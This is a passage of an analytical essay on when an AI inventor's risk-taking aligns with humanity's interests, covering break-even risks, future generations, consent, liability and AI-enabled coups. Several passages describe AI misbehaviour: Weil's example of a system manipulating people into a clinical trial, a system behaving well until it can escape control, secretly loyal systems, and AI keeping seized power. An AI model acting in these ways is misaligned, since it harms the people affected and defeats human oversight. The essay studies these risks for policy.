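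Less ambitious medicine makes little difference if the only choice is between launching now and never launching. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to 80, a launch that offered 1,400 years would still increase life expectancy at any risk below 94%. But better medicine matters a great deal to someone who can wait. In Bostrom's example, a world expects the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for a very safe machine, and fewer would die during the wait than die in ten years at today's rates.

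In another of his calculations, mortality falls to the 1,400-year level as soon as the machine exists, before anyone deploys it. With a 3% discount rate, this makes the best pause only somewhat longer, because impatient people still want the better life they expect from the machine, and most of the improvement in safety comes early in the pause. With a 1.5% rate, the best pause is much longer in the most dangerous cases.

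Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is, although he considers it more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. This is a serious gap in the case for haste, because a selfish 40-year-old has decades in which a treatment might arrive. The objection is much weaker for an 85-year-old, who can't count on one.

The medical work might also depend on the dangerous technology. In a comment on *The costs of caution*, one reader argued that people can slow the kind of AI that leads to dangerous abilities without delaying medicine, as long as the two kinds of work look different. The reader conceded that this isn't exactly true, because a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might automate medical research. In that case some people would die because of a pause, though probably far fewer than if all medical progress had to stop.

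Alex P expects that even tangible progress against ageing would make longevity enthusiasts less opposed to slowing AI down. This fits the timing formula, and it means medical research on ageing could make selfish inventors more cautious about AI.

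## People not yet born and people who were not asked

The limits on how much risk is worth taking for richer and longer lives are based only on the interests of people already alive. If all eight billion of them had the inventor's hopes and fears, she would take exactly the risk they wanted. Whether that risk would be right for humanity depends on whether "humanity" includes people not yet born.

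### Two meanings of "humanity"

On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes are good or bad because of how they affect particular people, which in this debate usually means people now alive. On an *impersonal view*, the welfare of possible future people matters too, even if the choice determines whether they ever exist.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives the usual reason for leaving out people who will be born in a hundred years, though doing so may look arbitrary because they will be as real as anyone alive today. A decision that matters greatly to the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, so different people are born. Someone born after a bad decision can't complain that it made her worse off, because without it she would not have existed.

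The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a well-known test of these views in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the planet may stay habitable for another billion years.

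With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one would kill another 80 million. If only those deaths count, going from peace to the smaller war is 99 times as bad as going from the smaller war to the larger one. But those last 80 million people might have had trillions of descendants. If lives that never begin count as a loss, Parfit's ranking follows.

People's judgments about extinction depend heavily on what they are asked to consider. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

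A selfish inventor with no shelter would have a 99% chance of dying in a war that killed 99% of people, and a 100% chance in a war that killed everyone. Her own risk of death would give her a strong reason to prevent either war, but almost no reason to care whether anyone survived.

### How future people lower the acceptable risk

*Astronomical Waste* begins with an apparent argument for haste. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars, and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers can simulate human minds, the loss is closer to 10^29 lives a second.

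He still concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future would last one billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one in 100 million.

That conclusion assumes the impersonal view. The paper adds that someone with a person-affecting view must also consider the danger that people now alive will die of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom's 2026 limits, including the 97% one, come from weighing those two dangers, so they don't contradict what he wrote in 2003.

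A small example shows how quickly future people change the answer. Suppose a working machine would make the rest of everyone's life half as good again, including the inventor's, so that everyone alive has a break-even risk of 33%. Suppose also that the next generation could launch the machine with no risk at all, but too late for anyone now alive. Future people would then get the machine either way, provided nobody had destroyed the world first. An early launch gives them nothing and exposes them to the whole risk. If their lives are together worth *F* times the remaining lives of people now alive, launching early is better only if

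*p* < 0.5 / (1.5 + *F*).

The table gives each future life the same value as the remaining life of an average person alive today. This is a low estimate, since a newborn has more years ahead.

| Future people who count | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 8 billion | 20% |
| 80 billion | 4.3% |
| 800 billion | 0.5% |
| 10,000 trillion | 1 in 2.5 million |

The number in the last row is a conservative estimate of how many people could yet live on Earth, taken from Bostrom by Häggström (2025) in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. In every row, the inventor's interests match those of everyone alive. At a risk of 15%, she would launch with their full support, but this would be a mistake if we also counted even 80 billion future people. The 97% limit for a life of 1,400 years drops to 49% if we count 8 billion future people who would live equally long, and to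 about 1% if we count 800 billion.

The example depends on somebody being able to launch later. If the only choice were to launch now or never, and future people would gain as much as people now alive, the limit would stay at 33% no matter how many future people there were. If the machine were the only way to reach the stars, never launching it could be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently cut off most of what humanity might become. The impersonal view therefore supports a later, safer launch much more clearly than a permanent ban.

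Häggström is wary of the largest numbers. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths if only people now alive count, and to 10 billion using the estimate for Earth. With some estimates for space settlement, even a risk of 10^-30 would amount to trillions of deaths. He thinks he runs a greater risk than that of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street, and he doesn't propose to stop crossing streets. He now considers future generations "an impractical detour" when AI might kill people who are already alive. But the limit in the table falls even without astronomical numbers. Counting 80 billion people, only ten generations of the present size, lowers it from 33% to 4.3%.

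*Astronomical Waste* sums up its advice as "Minimize existential risk!", but one can reject this maxim even on the impersonal view. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% worse through permanent authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100, the future is worth 99 on average without this government and only 95 with it. A ban on a dangerous technology could also make the future worse on average if enforcing it required that kind of government.

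### How much caution people alive today should want

Nobody needs the impersonal view to conclude that the world is too careless. Shulman and Thornley argue this with the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it is spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population that should stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's own risk of dying in one during the next decade is then at least

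5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1%,

which is about ten times her risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. On assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

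The weakest step is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they defend mainly by saying it is a low bar. There is some room for error, because even with the cautious figures the measures would pay for themselves if they reduced the risk by 0.062 points, or by 0.077 points counting only Americans now alive.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

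In his model, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A population that cared only about itself should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

Nobody knows how much risk such spending would remove, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. By his approximation, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety in the main case. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would buy only 30 cents' worth, and the best level of spending would be zero.

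Shulman and Thornley estimated that less than $100 million a year was being spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI when they wrote. One per cent of US GDP is about $280 billion, which is 2,800 times as much. Spending has probably grown since then, but it is very unlikely to have grown that much.

Counting one future generation, as large as the present one, raises the optimal spending on reducing risk in Jones's main case from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The remaining risk falls only from 0.67% to 0.56%, because the initial spending already removes most of the risk that spending can remove. This fits Shulman and Thornley's claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one devoted to the far future. They prefer the ordinary policy partly because the argument from future generations "overshoots". It would justify extreme sacrifices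 for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject a government that demanded them.

The two policies differ more over refuges, which are large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone now alive, but they could turn Parfit's war that kills everyone into his war that kills 99% of people. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, that would come to $1.65 billion a year.

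It is harder to agree on when to launch AI than on how much to spend on making it safer. Jones addresses only the spending and assumes that somebody will develop AI. Delaying a launch can deprive living people of AI's benefits, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation might mean these people miss out on cures. People who consider only the interests of the living and people who also consider future generations could therefore support the same safety programme and still disagree by decades about the launch date.

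A selfish inventor might not pay even for safety that everyone alive should want. Suppose a $1 billion programme reduces the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth $1,000 to each American and $330 billion to Americans in total. But it is worth only $1,000 to the inventor, who would have to value her own life at $10 trillion to justify paying for it herself. Many people would benefit from a safer world, but as Shulman and Thornley put it, "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest".

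### Asking the passengers

Even if launching the machine were good for everyone now alive and everyone to come, one person would be imposing the gamble on the rest. Häggström compares this to a taxi ride. The driver reaches a bridge that has started to open and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. Häggström contrasts the driver, who at least asked, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

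The driver would die in the crash too, but nobody thinks this excuses him from asking. Refusal looks easier in this example than it would be with a very powerful technology, because only five minutes are at stake. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping might be the best choice, but the driver should still ask.

Häggström concludes that the leading AI companies are acting impermissibly, partly because he puts the current risk of extinction well above 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny need not agree, and Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to worry about. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately,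 because 35 releases at 2% each carry a combined risk of just over 50%, which a person who consents to one release has not agreed to.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but this rule is hard to extend to a whole population. One person could stop a project if everyone had the right to refuse, but without that right it is misleading to call the arrangement consent. The same problem arises outside AI. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that giving everyone a veto would create "a society of stalemates", in which people could stop their neighbours from driving through town or heating their houses with coal.

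Hansson also rejects the idea that a risk is acceptable whenever its total expected benefits exceed its expected harms. In one of his examples, a chemical factory has a dangerous gas leak. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. He adds that expected values are a good guide when many separate risks average out, as in road safety, but no number of other decisions can average out a nuclear war. The same is true of extinction.

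His own proposal starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override this right if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. His 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk* also deals with reciprocity and equal influence over decisions. Driving roughly meets these conditions, because drivers endanger one another and their neighbours, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and voters can change the speed limit.

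The inventor's machine does much worse. It might benefit anyone who received its cures, but the inventor endangers billions of people who impose no comparable risk on her, and she alone decides whether to switch it on.

### The surgeon who doesn't ask

Bostrom's comparison of a launch to heart surgery assumes that the patient decides. Suppose instead that a surgeon operates on a conscious patient without asking her. He correctly estimates that she has a 20% chance of dying in the operation, would otherwise die within a year, and would gain decades if it succeeded. The operation is probably in her interest, but the surgeon still wrongs her. She might have preferred to spend her last year with her children rather than risk dying in surgery, and the choice was hers even if she would have chosen the operation. By Hansson's conditions, the operation may be to her advantage, but she has no influence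 over it.

A surgeon who will die if his patient does has an excellent reason to check the odds and operate carefully, but he has no more right than any other surgeon to operate without asking. The same limit applies to the argument that an inventor's interests coincide with humanity's. If she shares everyone's fate, that is some evidence that she will be careful with their lives, but it doesn't give her permission to risk them.

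Doctors operate without asking when a patient is unconscious and would die before she could answer. But people can vote and argue about a new technology, and most of them would survive a year or two spent asking them. These differences weaken the claim an inventor might make that humanity is in a similar position to the patient because eight billion people can't sign a consent form.

Häggström therefore calls for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. This is a weaker standard than the individual consent a doctor needs, because people who voted against the risk would bear it too. It is also hard to meet worldwide. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even an ideal American election would leave everyone else without a say. Häggström wants American regulation first, then binding international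 agreements.

Future people can't vote. In the earlier example, everyone now alive might vote for a launch at a 30% risk. They could then no longer complain that nobody asked them, but the risk would still be about seven times too high if 80 billion future people counted.

### Deaths from waiting

People who want an early launch can make the same complaint about consent against a delay. If the machine would have cured people, some will die because of the delay, and nobody asked them either. An 85-year-old, for example, might gladly accept the risk of an early launch rather than wait.

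Delaying a powerful technology could lead to many deaths that it would have prevented. Suppose a machine has a 20% risk of killing everyone and would otherwise prevent all deaths at once. About 62 million people die each year, so waiting a year would lose 0.8 × 62 million, or about 50 million, lives on average. If a year of research cut the risk to 18%, it would also save an average of 2% of 8 billion people, or 160 million. If the research cut the risk only to 19.6%, it would save 32 million, fewer than the 50 million lost by waiting.

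One answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. Old age or disease kills the person who waits, whereas a failed launch kills people who might have lived for decades. This is a good defence of an inventor who declines to launch, but a weaker one of a government that bans the machine, because a ban stops a willing inventor from helping willing patients. A better defence of the ban is that the inventor can't limit the risk to willing patients. A dying patient can volunteer for an experimental drug without endangering her neighbours, but using the machine would endanger them too.

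Delay is also easier to correct than a failed launch, which would leave nobody to correct it. Voters who regret waiting can allow the launch a year later, although that would be too late for people who died in the meantime.

The reply still shows that leaving the machine off needs a justification too. Hansson acknowledges that actual consent is of little help when every option carries risks and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others prefer. But this doesn't entitle the inventor to decide alone. If launching and waiting would both lead to the deaths of people who object, people on both sides have an equal claim to take part in the decision, and the inventor's own stake doesn't give her a stronger one.

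## Outcomes that are good for the inventor and bad for others

A technology can change the world drastically and leave its inventor better off but most other people worse off. The coincidence argument assumes instead that extreme outcomes reach everyone, including the inventor, just as a taxi driver who misjudges a jump over a canal dies with his passengers. The table compares each outcome with leaving the machine off.

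| | Good for others | Bad for others |
|---|---|---|
| Good for the inventor | A cure for ageing that everyone receives | Mass unemployment that makes her rich; a disaster she survives with her fortune; rule by a small group that includes her |
| Bad for the inventor | A useful machine that rivals copy, which bankrupts her | Human extinction |

The coincidence argument covers only the cure and the extinction. Inventors sometimes lose while others gain. Marie Curie probably died from her long exposure to radiation, and doctors still use radiation to treat cancer. A selfish inventor who expects to lose won't build the machine, which usually deprives other people of a benefit without endangering them. Safety research is an exception because neglecting it can endanger people, and firms do too little of it when others share the benefit, as the law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *The limits of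 liability* (2024).

The more worrying conflicts are those in which the inventor gains and others lose, because she then has a reason to go ahead.

### Harms the inventor survives

An AI system might replace 100 million office workers, each earning $50,000 a year. If employers paid the inventor's company $10,000 a year for each worker it replaced, the workers would lose $5 trillion a year, the company would gain $1 trillion, and the other $4 trillion would go to the employers and their customers. Total output wouldn't fall, and it would rise if the workers found other useful things to do. Until then, the workers might suffer badly. With the log utility Jones uses, someone whose consumption falls from $40,000 to $20,000 loses about 12% of her welfare.

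A government could tax the winners and compensate the workers, so this conflict is easier to repair than the others. But the workers generally can't sue the inventor, because selling something cheaper than human labour is not a legal wrong.

A pandemic could kill the inventor, but she may have a refuge. In the earlier example, a rich inventor whose life would become 5% better accepted a risk of extinction of at most 4.8%. If the danger is a pandemic instead, and her refuge would save her 95% of the time, she might accept far more. Let *p* be the chance that her machine causes the pandemic, and suppose that life in the refuge would be as good as her life is now. Switching the machine on then has an expected value of

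(1 − *p*) × 1.05 + *p* × 0.95 × 1,

which is better than leaving it off whenever *p* is below 50%. If life in the refuge would be only half as good, the limit is 8.7%. A refuge therefore makes her much bolder only if she expects to live well after everyone else has fallen ill. This seems optimistic, since she would soon need medicines and spare parts that other people make.

Distance can protect an inventor, just as a refuge can. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American company that owned most of the firm running the plant, later settled for $470 million, and its chief executive never stood trial. Similarly, Weil notes that if an AI developer harms people in a country where it owns little, the victims may win in court and still struggle to collect the money.

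### When the inventor cannot pay

The usual remedy for harm to strangers is liability, which makes whoever caused it pay for it. Under strict liability a person pays however careful she was, while under a negligence rule she pays only if she took too little care. If she must pay for all the harm she causes, she has as much reason to avoid it as if it had happened to her.

This fails when the harm is greater than everything she owns, a difficulty that Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, exactly as she would if the harm were $30,000. So she compares the benefit of a risky activity with

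cost of care + probability of an accident × her assets,

when society would want her to use the full harm in place of her assets.

Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars of damage. If an accident would do $5 billion of damage and has a 1% probability, the expected harm is $50 million, but the company expects to pay only $1 million because it can't pay more than the $100 million it has. If nuclear power saves it $10 million compared with coal, it builds the plant, although society loses $40 million on average. It also refuses to spend $2 million on a safety system that would halve the risk, because the system would reduce the expected harm by $25 million but the company's expected payment by only $500,000.

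A negligence rule can give a company a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a careful company pays nothing. Under strict liability, a company with $300 million would still refuse to install the safety system, since it would save only $1.5 million in expected payments. If a negligence rule treated the system as part of proper care, the company would install it to avoid an expected payment of $3 million. But it would then pay nothing for accidents that happened despite the system, so it would have even less reason to decide against building the plant.

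Weil favors holding AI developers strictly liable, as courts already do with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts in negligence cases usually consider whether a developer took the standard precautions, not whether it should have released the system at all. A developer can take every standard precaution and still endanger the public if nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough.

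Shavell suggests that the law could require insurance. The electricity company would have to pay a premium of about $50 million, equal to the expected harm, and would choose coal. This works well if insurers can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, the insured company may take less care than before, because it no longer risks its own assets. The law could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this could exclude firms whose work is worthwhile. For example, a small chemical company might be able to pay for the harm it causes on average but not for its worst possible accident.

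Compulsory insurance also requires somebody to sell it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers who specialise in AI think the biggest developers may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the few firms to insure against errors by AI models, covers up to $50 million. The head of another AI insurer said that developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

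Character.AI, a chatbot company, shows on a small scale how victims and founders can fare differently. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits alleging that its chatbots encouraged children to harm themselves. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company and Google had already agreed to settle several families' claims. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company put its assets and its liabilities at $50–100 million each, and that Google had rehired its founders in 2024. The founders therefore had other jobs when the company filed, while nobody yet knows how much the claimants will receive.

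Shareholders, too, usually lose no more than they invested when a company fails. Shavell mentions making them pay from their own assets, and threatening people with prison when they have too little money to fear a lawsuit. Prison may also deter a billionaire more than a financial penalty would, because she could lose most of her fortune without living any worse.

### Paying for near misses

A company that expects an accident to bankrupt it has no financial reason to care whether the accident would kill one million people or ten million. Weil proposes collecting some of the damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the harm, plus punitive damages for the risk.

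In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough willing participants, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil proposes that juries, with help from experts, estimate how much uninsurable harm a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected.

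The proposal works only if near misses are common. If 1,000 of them occur for every catastrophe, the damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most a court could collect at once. If that maximum is $10 billion, they can cover a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. Extinction would cost $8,000 trillion even at $1 million a life, so covering it would take 800,000 near misses.

The damages might still help a lot, because a company has a strong reason to avoid losing $10 billion even if that is a tiny part of the expected harm. But a developer could learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts that the method fails if an AI system gives no warning. He adds that developers may move to countries with weaker laws, and that government officials care more about politics than damages.

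Liability law cannot make an inventor pay for human extinction, because no victims, courts or defendants would be left. Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem, even though the inventor would pay the premium in advance. Insurers know they would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so competing insurers would have no reason to charge for that risk.

A government could tax the risk, forbid the project or imprison people who endanger others, but it would have to act before the catastrophe. Otherwise, the only penalty an inventor faces for causing extinction is their own death, which is a tiny part of the total harm.

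### Rule by a small group

An inventor who seizes power can escape liability without killing anyone, because she controls the courts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make seizing power much easier. Davidson discusses the paper at length in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan (2025).

Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, so either group can stop a coup by refusing. AI that could do their work would remove this protection. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to her, and they might stay loyal after the army bought them. A few people might also have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking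 and designing weapons.

For a small group to stage a coup using AI, the AI must be able to replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, which probably includes fighting and guarding buildings as well as office work. The group must control such AI while nobody else has anything comparable. Other people must also fail to notice the plot or to act in time.

These conditions may not all hold. A government could send soldiers to occupy a company's data centres before the company had any weapons of its own. This is a good objection to a founder seizing power alone, but a weaker one for a president, who already commands the soldiers. If several companies had similar systems, each could help defend the country against the others. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers train AI to refuse to assist a coup and that they let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties.

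People plotting a coup with AI would be taking a risk themselves. They would have to give AI systems enough weapons and authority to defeat a government, with few people left to supervise them. If the systems turned out to have aims of their own, they could keep that power, which should worry a selfish plotter and should worry everyone else even more.

A small example shows how completely interests can diverge. Let death be worth 0 and life today be worth 80 to everyone. If the inventor's machine works, she rules the world. Her life is then worth 100 to her, but her subjects' lives are worth only 50 to them. If the machine kills everyone with probability *p*, the expected value of switching it on is

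- (1 − *p*) × 100 for the inventor,
- (1 − *p*) × 50 for everyone else.

The inventor switches the technology on at any risk below 20%. The others would want it off even at zero risk, because their outcome is worth 50 with it on and 80 with it off.

Safety research can then make other people worse off. At a 25% risk of death, the inventor is afraid to switch the machine on, and everyone keeps a life worth 80. If research cuts the risk to 15%, she switches it on, and the others get an average of 0.85 × 50 = 42.5.

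A failed coup, unlike extinction, leaves people who can punish the plotter. Suppose the machine is perfectly safe, but if the coup fails she goes to prison, where her life is worth 10. She then attempts the coup only if the chance of failure is below 22%. Anything that makes a coup more likely to fail, such as an independent army or a rival with similar AI, therefore deters her even if she doesn't fear the machine.

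The example assumes an ambitious and fairly unkind ruler. As Bostrom and colleagues suggest, most people probably don't want power over others that much. A ruler who cared even slightly about her subjects could also make them all rich at little cost to herself, and some of them might then prefer her rule to life today. But they would still have no way to remove her if she changed her mind, or to choose her successor.

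### Inventors who welcome machine successors

The coincidence argument also assumes that inventors regard human extinction as the worst outcome. Some people who helped develop AI and robotics do not. *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit human culture instead of human genes. Moravec expected people to give way to them eventually, as parents give way to their children. Someone who holds this view can accept the end of biological humans without thinking that everything valuable has ended.

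Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error from rewards. He bases his view of the future on four claims, listed in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025):

1. The world has no consensus.
2. People will eventually create true intelligence.
3. It will surpass the intelligence of people today.
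4. Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and wants people to embrace it with courage and pride. He has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

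Sutton thinks that people and AI could both flourish through decentralised cooperation, and he isn't calling for anyone's death. When asked about human extinction, he said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay attacking such views, quotes this answer.

Even if all four of Sutton's claims are true, they predict only who will have power. To welcome the result, one also has to believe that the successors would make the universe better, or at least no worse. If succession is inevitable, nobody needs to hurry it, and anyone who cares what the successors will be like has a good reason to take time over creating them.

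The break-even formula shows how much such beliefs matter. Let an inventor's present prospects be worth 1 to her and a successful launch be worth 1 + *g*, as before, but let extinction with machine successors be worth *s* instead of 0. She launches whenever

*p* < *g* / (1 + *g* − *s*).

If success is worth 10% more than the present, she will launch at a risk of extinction of up to 9.1% when *s* is 0, up to 17% when *s* is 0.5, and anything short of certainty when *s* is 1. She is acting on her moral values rather than narrow self-interest, and people have often been willing to die for a cause, so the prospect of her own death may not deter her.

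*Suicidal Compassion* presents utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, as a greater concern than people who admire intelligence for its own sake. Utilitarians value a machine's happiness as much as a person's. If machines could be far happier than people on the same amount of electricity, the greatest total might come from a world without people. The essay cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. These are his own estimates, not survey results.

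According to the essay, utilitarians at AI companies may not want people to die out, but they might risk it. For example, if voters decided to keep AI under human control, a utilitarian who believed that this would waste an enormous amount of future happiness might still release AI systems that could take control.

A utilitarian could reply that people and machines can share the universe. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a compromise in which very happy machines get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. An essay in AI Frontiers compares this to keeping humans in a terrarium. But if the resources are the roughly ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the human share is about a billion stars. The essay's better objection is that nobody can guarantee humans even this much.

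Utilitarians also have reasons for caution. Nobody knows whether machines can feel anything, and a universe full of unfeeling machines would be worthless to a utilitarian. Bostrom calculates in *Astronomical Waste* that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes a good future slightly more likely. So a consistent utilitarian should wait until people understand machine minds much better. This reply is strong against haste but weaker in the case of the vote, because a utilitarian who thought the ban would last forever might see no point in waiting.

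The evidence that utilitarians would defy such a vote is weak. The essay mostly cites friendships, marriages and careers that connect AI companies to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These connections make it likely that some staff have utilitarian sympathies, but they don't show what those staff would do if they had to choose between human survival and happy machines.

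The essay recommends "Eigenism" instead, the view that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. This would protect humans from being replaced by machines they have no close connection to. But an inventor who cares most about those closest to her may also put her friends and colleagues ahead of the public, so Eigenism may do little to prevent rule by a small group.

### Wanting to see it happen

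An inventor can also accept danger out of curiosity. At the launch of the chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, said that intelligence far greater than our own would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025; Scientific American, 2025).

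Musk may have meant only that he expects superhuman AI to arrive whatever he does, and that he finds some consolation in watching. He did not say that he would accept a greater risk of extinction to see it.

But curiosity could make someone accept more risk, because the reward arrives even if the machine then kills her. Suppose that seeing the machine work is worth a tenth of the rest of the rich inventor's life, and that a good outcome would make that life 5% better. Her break-even risk rises from 4.8% to

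(0.05 + 0.10) / 1.05 = 14%.

Other people might enjoy watching too, but probably not as much as someone who has spent her career trying to build the machine.

Curiosity, like the wish for a longer life, should make an older inventor more impatient than a younger one. But it also gives both of them a reason to want the machine not to kill them, because they presumably want to see what happens next.

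## Mistaken estimates and competition among inventors

An inventor can want what humanity wants and still destroy humanity by mistake. Suppose she expects no private bonus, owns no shelter and has no fondness for machine successors. She and everyone else have a break-even risk of 20%. The true risk is 50%, but she estimates it at 5%. She switches the machine on because she thinks everyone would want her to, as they would if her estimate were right.

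If only one inventor could build the machine, an honest mistake about its risks might make her too cautious as easily as too reckless. When several inventors can each act alone, these errors no longer balance, because one inventor who underestimates the risks is enough to get the machine built.

### The most optimistic team decides

Suppose five teams could each build a machine that would kill everyone. They study the danger independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the machine safe. Humanity survives only if all five teams recognize the danger. The probability of that is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one team goes ahead is 41%. With 20 teams it would be 88%.

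Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several parties share a goal and each can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the act happens too often. They compare this to an auction, where the winning bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. In their model, each party's estimate of a project's value contains a random error, and a party goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the project's harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation), a single party goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four parties does so about 50% of the time.

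Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The harm comes from undue optimism about a fatal project, because the caution of the others can't undo it. Undue pessimism about a good project does little harm, since another party will usually carry it out. In 1859, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who reportedly thought a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and they became the country's most hated pest.

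The 41% figure holds only if the teams make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of disaster would be 10%. AI companies hire one another's staff and read the same research, so their mistakes are probably partly shared.

### Who becomes an inventor

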